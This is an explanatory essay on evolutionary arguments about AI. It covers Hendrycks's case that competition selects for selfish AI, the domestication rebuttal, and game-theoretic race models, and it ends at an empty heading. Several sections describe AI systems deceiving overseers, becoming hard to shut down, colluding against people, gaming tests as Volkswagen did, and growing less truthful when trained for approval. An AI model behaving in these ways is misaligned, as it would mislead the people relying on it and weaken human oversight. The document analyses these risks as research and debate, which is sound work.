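# Darwinian accounts of AI populations and what they predict for human survival

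## What natural selection needs, and what it could act on in AI

Darwinian accounts of artificial intelligence treat AI systems, and the firms and ideas around them, as evolving populations, and use this to try to predict how people will fare. An early version appeared in 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, when the English novelist Samuel Butler predicted in an article called "Darwin among the Machines" that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world. He also expected the machines to treat people kindly, because they would depend on us for their existence.

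Present-day writers treat those two predictions separately. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition will favour AI systems that displace people. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) takes up the point about dependence and asks when it would favour AI that benefits people. Both arguments require that natural selection can act on AI, so that has to be settled first.

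### Lewontin's three conditions

A population evolves by natural selection when its members differ from one another (variation), offspring resemble their parents (heredity), and some kinds of individual leave more offspring than others because of their traits (differential reproduction). The usual source for these three conditions is *The Units of Selection*, in which the geneticist Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to them.

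Natural selection does not require genes. Lewontin pointed out that the list specifies no mechanism of inheritance, and that a population would evolve just as well if children resembled their parents through culture. Selection does not require life either. Lewontin described experiments in which Spiegelman and colleagues mixed RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, with its building blocks and an enzyme that copies it, in a tube that contained nothing alive. Copying mistakes produced mutants, and the RNA that was copied faster took over the mixture. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute.

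The philosopher of biology Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, later revised Lewontin's conditions in ways that matter for AI. Lewontin had required fitness, the expected rate at which a type leaves copies of itself, to be heritable. Godfrey-Smith showed that a heritable trait is enough. If tall individuals have more offspring and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height gives no advantage from then on. An offspring can also differ considerably from its parent, as long as it resembles the parent more than it resembles a random member of the parent's generation. And variation can be deliberate, as when an engineer alters a model, although selection then explains less of the result.

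The conditions also hold when people do the selecting, as dog breeders do. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI can meet the conditions this way, but deny that we can infer much from this alone about what AI will be like.

Much of the literature describes selection in terms of replicators. *Darwin's LLMs*, a short blog post, gives the biologist Richard Dawkins's definition, "any entity in the universe of which copies are made", and notes that digital files and ideas both qualify. A replicator matters for selection when its own features affect how often it gets copied. Philosophers distinguish it from the interactor, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* defines as the entity that interacts as a whole with its environment and so causes some replicators to be copied more than others. For a chatbot, the stored file is the replicator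 and the running system that customers like or dislike is the interactor. Godfrey-Smith doubts that selection needs replicators at all, because offspring need only resemble their parents, so things whose structure isn't faithfully copied could also be candidates for selection.

### Model lineages

The most literal candidate is the model family. A model consists largely of weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of them can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new data. The result is a variant with a known parent. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) formalises these relationships as a tree, with a base model at the root and exactly one parent for every model below it.

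*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced such families among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. One family, descended from IBM's Granite 3.1, had 147 members over five generations. IBM's model had eighteen direct children, and only two had children of their own. Reproduction is very uneven, but that alone does not prove that the successful models' traits caused the unevenness.

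Relatives also resembled one another more than random pairs did, which indicates heredity. But siblings resembled one another more than they resembled their parent, and random copying errors would produce the opposite pattern. Laufer and colleagues infer that the changes are fast and directed, with developers altering the parent in similar ways. The "genes" in the study were mostly descriptive labels such as licence, language and task (licences changed in about 15% of parent–child pairs, tasks in 23%). The study therefore provides little evidence about whether models inherit honesty or obedience, and the predictions about human survival depend on that.

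The number of published files is also a poor measure of population, because a single file may run on one machine or on thousands. Lo and Zhao count computing power instead. They define an individual as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model. A lineage is the set of individuals that share a heritable way of behaving, for example because they come from one model family or one training recipe. A generation is one cycle of training and release, which they put at three months to a year, and the offspring are the individuals carried over into the next cycle. By this measure, a family that doubles its computing power has doubled its population, even if nobody has trained a new model.

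Death is the Darwinian concept that fits AI least well. In Lo and Zhao's model, a failure can strike every instance of a lineage at once, and people or the lineage itself may then restore them. A retired model whose weights are still stored is closer to dormant than dead, because it can be run again. Parentage is also an imperfect fit. Developers sometimes merge several models into one. Boudry and Friederich stress that innovations spread across lineages until descent no longer forms separate branches, and that engineers may replace a design entirely. Hendrycks answers that even a model trained from scratch reuses earlier architectures, data and training environments. That reuse is enough for heredity under Godfrey-Smith's comparative test, but it may still be impossible to tell which earlier model was the parent.

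*Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) makes a more basic objection, that modern AI does not naturally have heritable variation because many models are single, monolithic entities that cannot generate any. The objection is right about one model on one server but seems wrong about the population, since developers supply the variation and Lewontin's conditions do not require it to come from a particular source. People also supply much of the selection. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) notes that, at least initially, humans will decide which systems get computing resources and hence which lineages grow.

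### Agents and their templates

An agent is a model inside a program that lets it act, for instance by running code or browsing the web. Operators start each agent from a template, a saved set-up that may include instructions, memories, tools and adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust the model). Another agent started from the same template is a copy, and a template with a rewritten instruction or a new tool is a variant.

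Inheritance is harder to identify, because most of what an agent learns during a job may be lost when the job ends. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes how OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents at once for about 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents shared findings and built on the promising ones. But their starts and stops count as births and deaths in the evolutionary sense only if some agents leave a changed template behind. Agents do this in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system that the same paper discusses. They modify their own code, test the results and keep the successful changes for later generations.

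This is a large departure from biology, where a blacksmith's strong arms do not pass to his children. Lo and Zhao compare three ways of adapting to a changed environment. In the Darwinian case, behaviour is fixed at birth and only the proportions of the types change. Lamarckian individuals learn and pass on what they have learned. In agent-directed evolution, each individual also produces several variants of itself, tests them and keeps the best. In their model, when learning works well enough, the agent-directed population adapts fastest and the Darwinian one slowest.

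In *Evolvable AI*, the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels use the term for AI whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves evolve. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that auditors ask of any agent system, "Can this system become a lineage?" Their test checks whether the system can start new instances, whether it has prompts, memories, tools or code that persist and can be altered, whether it faces selection pressures, and whether it has access to the outside world. On this view, the end of a single session hardly counts as death. Death would require the loss of every copy of the template, and an operator cannot always be sure of having found them all.

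### Ideas and personas passed on in text

Dawkins coined the word "meme" for a unit of culture that spreads from mind to mind as a gene spreads from body to body. One account of AI risk centers on memes, with AI as the means by which they exploit people. Hendrycks uses alchemy as an example of how memes spread and change. People taught it to one another and revised it as they learned more, and modern chemistry is in many ways its descendant.

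People copy an idea by retelling it, and a retelling that differs is a variant. Inheritance is the resemblance between what a person read and what they then wrote. A persona, meaning a character or manner that a chatbot takes on, could spread in the same way. If a user posts a conversation and it reaches another model through a search result or training data, that model may pick up some of the persona and reproduce it in its own replies.

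Ideas are the loosest fit of the four. They blend, so one text may have fifty parents, and nobody can say exactly where one idea stops and the next begins. It is also hard to say when an idea has died, since someone may read a forgotten page a century later. Hendrycks replies that selection requires only some similarity from one version to the next, not exact copying or reproduction. That is defensible as theory, but such a loose requirement makes it hard to test whether an idea is spreading because of its traits. Boudry and Friederich add that the meme's-eye view explains most when people copy without much reflection, and less when they deliberately shape what they pass on.

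### The firms that build AI

Economists have long compared markets with natural selection. Boudry and Friederich grant that many markets meet Lewontin's conditions, since products vary, descend from earlier products and sell at different rates. Firms also vary in their methods, for example in how long they test for safety. Those methods are inherited in the sense that they persist as employees come and go. The nearest thing to a copy of a firm is another firm that adopts its methods, through imitation or through staff who leave and take the methods with them. A firm dies when it closes or a rival absorbs it.

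Firms mostly grow instead of reproducing. Boudry and Friederich treat such growth, like that of empires, as a marginal case of Darwinian evolution. Firms also copy each other's successes, so a losing firm can survive by dropping the trait that put it behind. Microsoft did this with its web browser. According to Hendrycks, Internet Explorer lost its users, Microsoft issued the final version in 2022, and its replacement runs on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Where only a handful of firms lead a field, luck may affect the outcome as much as their traits do.

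The four populations are nested, since firms run agents, agents run on models, and all of them pass on text. Selection at one level can therefore work against selection at another. Lewontin gives an example from the mould *Aspergillus*. An abnormal particle multiplies faster than the normal kind inside the cell, but moulds that carry only the abnormal kind die. An agent template could likewise spread quickly inside a company and ruin it.

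### A worked example

Suppose two types of AI start with equal numbers, and one grows by 10% per release cycle and the other by 5%. After *t* cycles, the ratio of the faster type to the slower is (1.10/1.05)^*t*. After fifty cycles, the faster type has grown about 117-fold and the slower about 11.5-fold, so the faster outnumbers the slower by roughly ten to one and makes up 91% of the total. With Lo and Zhao's cycle of three months to a year, fifty cycles take 12.5 to 50 years.

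The slower type never shrank, and the two types did not compete for anything. Lewontin made the same point with two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use. If one divides faster, selection is already under way. But the starting numbers matter a great deal. If the faster type begins as one in a thousand, it needs almost 150 cycles to equal the slower type in number.

Steady growth is also a simplification. Because growth compounds, an occasional crash does more damage than a simple average of the growth rates suggests. If the faster type loses 60% of its copies in one cycle out of every twenty, it multiplies by about 2.4 over those twenty cycles, while the slower, steadier type multiplies by about 2.7. Timing also matters. Godfrey-Smith describes two types whose members all have exactly two offspring, yet one type takes over because it reproduces sooner. A developer with a shorter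 release cycle could gain in the same way.

This arithmetic doesn't show whether people are harmed. The 10% type might spread because it cures diseases or because it flatters its users; Hendrycks observes that people can adopt a product because it is useful or because it merely appears useful. A prediction about people also requires a claim about how the type's spread affects them and whether the type depends on them.

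### Competitors, parasites and mutualists

Biologists have names for the main ways two populations can affect each other. Competitors use the same resources, so each does worse when the other is present, and neither needs the other. A parasite lives off a host it cannot do without, and lowers that host's fitness or welfare. Mutualists each do better together than alone.

One way to test whether AI is a parasite or a mutualist is to imagine each party's absence. If AI would do no worse after people disappeared, it is neither. If people would have been better off had AI never arrived, it is not a mutualist. The second test imagines that AI never arrived, rather than that it was taken away, because a society that has forgotten how to run its power grid without AI would suffer from losing it even if AI had left people worse off overall.

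Fitness can also be high when welfare is poor. Boudry and Friederich report that people and their livestock make up more than 96% of the mass of all mammals. Cattle have been extremely successful in terms of copies left, but few people would want humanity to succeed that way. The number of people may be enough to judge human survival, but not how AI treats people.

Writers on AI and evolution predict four outcomes. One is displacement, in which AI competes with people and wins. This requires self-sufficient AI, which can power, maintain and repair its own hardware without human labour, or at least AI that is becoming self-sufficient. Hendrycks fears this outcome, and Szathmáry, on the website of the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, warned that evolvable AI "will replace or at least dominate humans". Domination without replacement is closer to a second outcome, exploitation, in which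 people survive but AI, or the ideas that spread through it, benefits at their expense.

Mutualism ranges from a lasting exchange of services to a merger so close that selection acts on the partners as one. *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes Rainey and Hochberg's proposal that humans and AI could one day function as a single "evolutionary individual", much as two microbes once fused into the complex cell from which plants and animals descend.

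Self-defeating collapse is the outcome in which AI harms the people it depends on so badly that it fails too. Biologists call the harm a parasite does to its host virulence, and a parasite can be so virulent that it runs out of hosts. Natural selection cannot anticipate this, so a type can keep spreading while it uses up what it lives on. Collapse is possible only while AI still needs people. If AI has become self-sufficient by the time the damage is done, the outcome is displacement instead.

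## The view that competition selects for selfish AI

Hendrycks, of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, gives the fullest argument for displacement. He argues that natural selection may become the dominant force in AI development, because competition among firms and militaries will decide which systems spread. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both premises hold, the most influential AI systems will tend to deceive people, gain power and push people out of the roles they now fill.

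"Selfish" here describes behaviour that helps a system spread while harming others, intentionally or not. Hendrycks's example is the male lion that kills a rival's cubs. Their mother then mates again sooner, so a gene for killing rivals' cubs would outcompete a gene for sparing all cubs. In the same sense, he counts an AI that takes over a job as selfish even if it has no concept of a worker.

This definition of selfishness is broad enough to include the power loom, which spread because it replaced weavers but could not deceive anyone. The argument is strongest in this broad sense, since firms do buy machines that replace labour. The catastrophe Hendrycks fears requires a narrower kind of selfishness, in which systems mislead their overseers or resist shutdown, so he has to give separate reasons why competition would favour those traits.

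### From firms to their systems

AI meets Lewontin's conditions so easily that Hendrycks treats the first premise as a matter of degree. He expects selection to be strong if there are many varied systems, they adapt fast, and firms or states compete intensely.

He also points to the history of AI, in which developers gave up some understanding and control at each step in exchange for performance. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. Twenty years later, AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and it was much stronger and much harder to understand. Large language models then picked up abilities that their developers had not planned and sometimes did not want. This is decent evidence that developers will make that trade, but a system can be hard to understand without being selfish.

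Hendrycks uses a fictional scenario to explain how pressure on firms could change the traits of their AI systems. At first, companies give AI agents narrow tasks and employees check the results. After months or years without a correction, the checks start to look like a waste of money. When an agent has written good advertisements from detailed briefs for a year, its company just tells it to produce a new campaign. The agent needs more power to carry out such broad instructions, so the company gives it access to bank accounts, control over other AIs, and authority to hire and fire. Companies that insist on human approval are slower and more expensive, and they lose business to those that don't.

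Companies also differ in the limits they set. One might tell its agent not to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, plus some profitable illegal things. If that makes its company more successful, the company runs more copies of the agent and rivals imitate it. Lawless AI can spread this way even if nobody wants it. But the extra options help only if the agent can judge when it can use them without being caught. Where regulators catch most violations, or customers avoid firms with lax agents, the looser instruction puts the company at a disadvantage.

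Systems that are hard to remove could spread with even less planning. Suppose a firm runs two equally good systems, one easy to switch off and the other tangled up in daily operations. When the firm cuts costs, it removes the first and keeps the second. If thousands of firms do the same, the surviving systems will be the ones that are hard to remove. This is probably Hendrycks's most convincing case, because it requires neither intelligence nor intent, and something similar already happens with old office software.

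In the last stage of the scenario, AI systems direct the design of new AI, and human intentions have less influence with each generation. Militaries face a harsher version of the same pressure. Hendrycks imagines commanders who put the chance of losing control of autonomous weapons at 10%, and the chance of losing the war without them at 100%. They might well accept that risk, and commanders on the other side would reason the same way.

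Boudry and Friederich reply that people domesticate AI by choosing which variants reproduce. Hendrycks doubts that people choose freely. He argues that a buyer who has to keep up with rivals will pick the most competitive system over the safest one, and he sees little point in distinguishing such a choice from natural selection.

### Why cooperation might not extend to people

Cooperation is common in nature. Vampire bats feed hungry members of their group, and worker ants never breed. Hendrycks accepts this, but argues that the mechanisms behind it would protect AIs from one another and would not protect people.

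One mechanism is kin selection. Under the rule named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, a gene for helping relatives spreads when *r* × *b* > *c*, where *r* is how closely the two are related, *b* is the benefit to the relative, and *c* is the cost to the helper. For full siblings *r* is one half, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. Between a person and an AI *r* is practically zero, so no benefit is large enough. Two agents that run on the same weights have an *r* close to one, so kin selection would favour AIs that help each other. Hendrycks notes that people are far more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that we would not like AIs to treat us as we treat cows.

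Reciprocity does not require relatedness. An animal may help another because it expects a return, or because a good reputation brings help from third parties. But the other side must have something to offer. People rarely cooperate with ravens, and Hendrycks thinks advanced AI would find people about as useful as people find ravens. In a set of lecture slides, Hendrycks adds that trade would lose its value for the same reason. Trade can benefit both sides even when one of them is better at everything, as economists might object, but this does not guarantee that people would earn enough to live on.

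Group selection favours traits that help one group beat another. Mixed groups of AIs and people would win such contests only if the people contributed something, and Hendrycks expects all-AI groups to do better. Group selection can also make outsiders worse off. Chimpanzees, for example, cooperate within their troop and attack other troops.

He also does not trust greater intelligence to make AI moral. Greater intelligence would protect people only if reason could discover moral truths, those truths were good for humans, and AI acted on them. He considers it folly to bet that all three conditions hold.

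Kin selection never protects people, and the other biological mechanisms stop protecting them once AI gains nothing from people. Hendrycks therefore predicts that AI will compete with people and displace them, and he expects its dependence on them to do little more than delay this. He compares advanced AI to an invasive species and fears that people will become a "displaced, second-class species". He considers making AI dependent by design, so that it works properly only when people are doing well. But he regards this as a short-term measure, because a variant without this requirement would be more efficient and would spread.

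He says less about the years before AI can do without people. During that time, reciprocity favours systems that treat people well, and later systems will descend from those. His prediction holds only if deceptive systems spread during this period or good behaviour erodes after it.

### Proposed countermeasures

Hendrycks proposes several overlapping safeguards because each has gaps, and he hopes the gaps will fall in different places. Some safeguards concern an AI's goals. For example, developers could train a system to follow the decisions of a simulated parliament, in which each moral theory gets seats in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true. If utilitarian delegates wanted to replace people with happier digital minds, Kantian delegates would object to the killing. The two sides might then agree to keep people alive and make them as happy as possible.

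Good goals are not enough, because a system can pass a test and behave differently afterwards. Volkswagen, for example, sold cars with software that cut emissions only during tests. Hendrycks would therefore add an artificial conscience, which is a separate module that blocks immoral actions before the agent takes them. He would also use tools that inspect a neural network for hidden plans. He expects selection to work against these safeguards as well. Even a perfect lie detector would miss a system that believed its own flattering account of itself, and the biologist Robert Trivers thinks people evolved self-deception to avoid being caught when they deceive others.

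He also suggests an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of AIs and people that would restrain any AI that tried to seize power. It would fail if one AI became stronger than all the others combined, or if its AI members colluded against people. He says regulators could approve AI designs before release, as the US aviation authority does with aircraft, and governments should withhold legal rights from AI for several decades, because such rights would limit people's power to decide which systems spread.

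Finally, he urges firms and states to cooperate closely enough to "extinguish competitive pressures". Only this would remove the cause. By his own account, a firm that pays for a conscience module is likely to lose ground to rivals that do not.

### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen was unconvinced. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on his blog, he objected that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80% without a formal model. Biology and economics are full of such models, and Cowen wanted one that took account of two things. (Lo and Zhao's 2026 model partly answers him by working out when dependence on people restrains AI.)

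Cowen first argues that people will reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, at least early on, and few people want a ruthless assistant. The second argument is that people can use principal–agent contracts, which tie the agent's reward to results because the principal can't fully observe the agent's work. If the agent doesn't mind risk, the contract can let it bear the whole gain or loss, giving it a full incentive to do the job well. An agent that dislikes risk needs some protection from bad luck. That protection weakens the incentive, so the agent will shirk somewhat but still do a fair amount of work. If AIs shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them, which would select against shirking.

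A contract of this kind works only if the AI responds to the reward and whoever offers it can verify the results. Hendrycks's Volkswagen example is a reason to doubt the second condition, since a system that can fake results collects the reward anyway. Cowen limits both points to an early period, and Hendrycks could accept them for that period without changing his forecast. They disagree mainly about what happens when people can no longer judge the work.

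### When buyers reward helpfulness

If people spread the AIs that please them, helpful AI has the highest fitness, and the premise that selection favours selfishness looks false. This selection begins before a product goes on sale. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, suggest analysing training on human feedback as cultural selection on AI. Hendrycks replies to the objection that people reward what they believe is helpful or true. An AI that knows more than they do can be rewarded for flattering them or leaving out inconvenient facts.

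An experiment gives this reply some support. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience with sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. Another AI model played the audience as 20 different characters, who chose the messages they preferred, and El and Zou trained each model on its winning messages. Harmful content, such as false product claims or disinformation, became more common in nine of ten comparisons, despite instructions to be truthful. In one sales test, the trained Llama model beat the original about 56% of the time, and its rate of false claims rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. Human judges also preferred its pitches in 520 of 925 cases.

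Training for approval can evidently make models more dishonest, but the experiment does not establish that dishonesty won the approval. More than 97% of the trained model's pitches contained no detected falsehood, so buyers were mostly rewarding something else. In one version of the sales test, Qwen's false claims rose from 0.91% to 1.43% while its success rate hardly changed. In the social media test, Llama became more popular while its disinformation fell.

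The formal model in *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what Cowen asked for. In it, users and developers interact repeatedly and copy the strategies that earn the most. Developers can pay extra to make their AI safe. Users can adopt the AI blindly, refuse it, or pay to check it and stop using it if it proves unsafe.

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer earns 4 per round from each user, safety costs 1 per round, there are ten rounds, and there is no penalty for unsafe AI. With a user who trusts blindly, an unsafe developer makes 4 per round and a safe one makes 3. With a user who checks, the safe developer still makes 3, but the unsafe one loses the customer after the first round and averages 0.4 over the ten rounds. Checking therefore makes safety the more profitable choice. But once all developers are safe, users who don't check do better because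 they avoid the expense. Others copy them, and unsafe developers can return.

Bashir and colleagues find that safe, widely used AI is a stable outcome only if the penalty for unsafe AI exceeds the cost of safety and users can still afford to check occasionally. Otherwise, people either use unsafe AI widely or stop using AI. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) describes an earlier model that includes regulators as a third population. In that model, safe AI can also evolve if regulation isn't too expensive and users base their trust on how effective the regulators are.

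Cowen's first consideration therefore makes Hendrycks's second premise depend on whether buyers can easily tell good work from bad. Competition favours AI that really helps buyers when they can, but otherwise it favours AI that seems to help them. Buyers will probably find checking harder as AI takes on work beyond their own abilities.

### Models of the race between developers

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) treat the first premise, about competition among firms, more formally in *To regulate or not*, which models pairs of developers racing for a large prize. A developer that follows safety rules pays a cost and moves at speed 1. One that ignores them moves at a higher speed *s*, but with probability *p* it suffers a setback that wipes out its gains. If inspectors catch it, it loses its income for that round. Developers tend to imitate whoever is doing better.

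When the prize is close and much larger than any income along the way, that income can be ignored. If the prize is worth 1 per round at normal speed, two safe developers who share it expect 1/2 each. Two unsafe developers work *s* times as fast but each loses everything with probability *p*, so they expect (1 − *p*)*s*/2 each. Both are therefore better off safe if *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*.

But an unsafe developer who meets a safe one wins the whole prize, with an expected gain of (1 − *p*)*s*, while the safe one gets nothing. If a developer is equally likely to meet either type, safe developers do better on average only when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*). With *s* at 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. When *p* is between them, developers face a dilemma, because they would all be better off if everyone were safe, but imitation leads them all to be unsafe.

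When the risk is above 78%, the danger is great enough that safe behaviour spreads without regulation. Below 33%, the racers do better by ignoring the rules, but this result counts only the racers. If setbacks also harmed bystanders, safety would be worth having at lower risks too, and the dilemma would cover a wider range.

The dilemma also grows with more competitors, because it becomes more likely that one of them cuts corners and wins. If the prize is far off, safe developers do well, and the risk of getting caught matters a good deal. That risk hardly matters in a short race, where one round's income is trivial next to the prize. To deter unsafe behaviour in a short race, a regulator would have to put the prize itself at risk.

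Han and colleagues' model supports Hendrycks's first premise under certain conditions, since competition in the model can spread behaviour that all the competitors would prefer to avoid. But only developers' safety policies evolve in the model, and the AI has no traits of its own, so we can't use it to determine whether developers who cut corners end up with systems that deceive people.

People in an experiment did not behave quite as this theory suggests. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants who raced in pairs online. A safe move took a player forward one step and an unsafe move one and a half. The winner received a prize but could lose everything, with a probability that rose with the share of unsafe moves to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. At this speed, the earlier thresholds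 would put a 60% risk inside the dilemma and a 90% risk above it, so as a rough guide, play should be safer at 90%. The researchers had also predicted this. They found no significant difference, and general attitudes to risk did not predict participants' choices either.

Participants did respond to their rivals. When the two players were level and a participant had just played safe, the odds that the participant would play unsafe next were roughly 80 to 90% higher if the rival had played unsafe. The effect in the paper's title is less certain because its statistical significance depended on which other factors the analysis included. These findings come from exploratory analyses of a short game and don't prove cause and effect. Still, they are a reason to doubt that developers will slow down just because the danger is high.

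Economists have recently modeled firms that choose their speed deliberately instead of imitating one another. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety, and firms devote a larger share to speed when there are more of them. If the market is big enough, they race even when they expect the race to do them more harm than good. Dziuda's explanation, in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, is that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

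In these models, competing firms do not always race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that risk disaster whenever their AI gets ahead of safety research. When the firms are equally advanced, both pause if their AI is only slightly ahead of safety research, and both race if it is far ahead. An early pause is therefore easier to sustain than a late one.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much labs would gain by coordinating. In its model, three labs race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human experts in every field. They take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research computing would stretch this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting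 group, so they are not evidence about how dangerous AI is. The comparison between policies is more informative. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets much less of the benefit.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed. In Gan's model, it would not slow the race. Even requiring every lab to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, instead of the assumed 5%, would lower the risk only from 75% to about 54%. This weakens the case for Hendrycks's countermeasures that make AI safer while the competition continues.

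In the model, the competition would also end if every lab published its discoveries immediately, because none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and Gan points out that foreign rivals would read the findings too.

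## The view that AI is domesticated

The race models explain how competition can push developers into doing what none of them wants, but not what the resulting AI is like. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks draws the wrong conclusion about that. They compare AI with dogs and livestock instead of wild animals, because people currently do the selecting.

### Darwinian spaces

Their argument uses a framework from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book, *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. Godfrey-Smith places each population on several scales, which together form what he calls a Darwinian space, whereas Lewontin's conditions sort processes into those that count as natural selection and those that don't. The scales include how faithfully offspring copy their parents, how far success depends on an individual's own features instead of luck, and how smooth the fitness landscape is. In a smooth landscape,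 a small change in design usually makes a small difference to fitness.

A paradigmatic Darwinian population has plenty of variation, accurate copying, a fairly smooth fitness landscape and specialised reproductive cells, such as eggs and sperm. Slime moulds are a more marginal case because they have no clear division between reproductive cells and the rest. Most computer viruses are also marginal because they copy themselves but never vary, so improvements can't build up.

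AI is far from the standard Darwinian case by several measures. In complex cells, copying errors change at most about one letter of DNA in ten billion per generation, and these errors supply much of the variation. Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks never makes clear whether variation in AI would come from copying errors or deliberate changes, or whether the changes would be small or large.

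Foresight matters most in the domestication view, and people use it in two ways. First, engineers choose which changes to try. Someone who understands aerodynamics can rule out a bad wing before building it, whereas blind selection can eliminate the wing only after it is built and fails. Second, people choose which variants to keep. This matters more for the argument because, even if every change were random, the outcome would depend on what people were looking for.

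Blind selection is biased toward self-preservation, which makes its results partly predictable. In almost any species, an animal that protects itself and secures food tends to leave more descendants, so self-preservation evolves repeatedly. A breeder can remove that bias by not breeding animals that bite.

### Who controls reproduction

Biologists usually call a population domesticated when people decide which individuals breed, and Boudry and Friederich apply the same criterion to AI. Domestication is a matter of degree. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most roam and choose their own mates. Dogs are a clearer case, because owners often killed dogs that attacked people, or at least kept them from breeding. Many breeds became meek and obedient, which is close to the opposite of selfish.

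Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He uses Lewontin's broad definition, which covers breeding, to establish that AI will evolve, then predicts selfishness from what blind selection does in the wild. In an appendix, Hendrycks defends ignoring the distinction between breeding and blind selection by saying it has little theoretical importance in biology. But the distinction greatly affects what a population evolves into, though it has little bearing on whether the population evolves. The criticism seems correct, which leaves Hendrycks to rely on his more specific reasons for thinking that people under pressure will choose badly.

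Appealing to selfish genes doesn't help his argument either. People like floppy ears on cocker spaniels, and saying that the spaniels' genes manipulate breeders by producing floppy ears adds nothing to that fact.

The AI that Boudry and Friederich had in view was fully domesticated in the sense that people controlled its reproduction. People decided what to build and what to release. GPT-5 did not come about because GPT-4 competed in the wild and left slightly altered copies of itself. Some developers use genetic algorithms, which breed candidate solutions inside a computer, but people start and stop those runs and decide what to do with the winners.

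A domesticated system can still be dangerous, because its traits depend on what its breeders want. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army that selects AI for lethality will get lethal AI even if it fully controls how that AI reproduces.

Hendrycks would say that a firm trying to keep up with its rivals can't make safety a priority. In response, Boudry and Friederich point to the history of other risky technologies. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. Pan Am's security failures, which the Lockerbie bombing exposed in 1988, led to expensive settlements and contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards.

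They concede that, unlike aircraft and reactors, AI has so many uses that regulators can't list every way it might fail, and that its own developers don't understand its inner workings. But they deny that either difference gives selfishness an advantage. Breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing any genetics, and their selection was not blind, even though it sometimes went wrong, as when some potato varieties turned poisonous.

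The airline comparison is weaker than they suggest, because everyone can see when a plane crashes. Hendrycks mostly worries about failures that the buyer never notices.

### Goals without a survival instinct

People often predict a chess program's moves by supposing that it wants to win. Boudry and Friederich don't object to this, but they point out that the "goal" applies only during a game. The program contains no information about what it is, how people made it or what would happen if someone deleted it, so calling it selfish would be a figure of speech.

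They expect developers to build systems that do have this information, known as situational awareness, because such systems will be more capable. If an aware system had its own survival as an unconditional goal, it would be selfish in the ordinary sense, whatever its designers wanted.

It is not obvious why training would produce that goal. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry quotes Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about nanotechnology and AI. Drexler argues that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, "not whole systems facing survival pressures". An animal passes on its genes only if it lives long enough to breed. In machine learning, an algorithm adjusts a model's parameters according to how well the model performs, and researchers reuse the architectures and procedures that gave good results. None of this requires a copy of the model to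 keep running. Drexler adds that a single AI product may consist of dozens of models that start on demand, do a brief task and stop, with no lasting unit that could have an interest in survival.

Boudry concludes that a chatbot's falsehoods only look like deception. A moth with deceptive markings has something to gain, because its genes spread if the markings work. He thinks a chatbot in use has nothing similar to gain, a claim he defended in a 2026 exchange in the journal *PNAS*.

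Drexler's argument gives good reason to doubt that ordinary training makes AI want to stay alive, but little reason to expect AI to be honest. An algorithm that keeps the best-scoring parameters will keep ones that produce convincing falsehoods wherever those falsehoods score well. El and Zou's sales models became less truthful in this way, although they had no stake in their own survival. Boudry overstates his case when he says that nothing about a deployed model's propagation depends on deceiving people. Firms keep the models that customers like, and they can train later models on customers' reactions.

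### If people lose control

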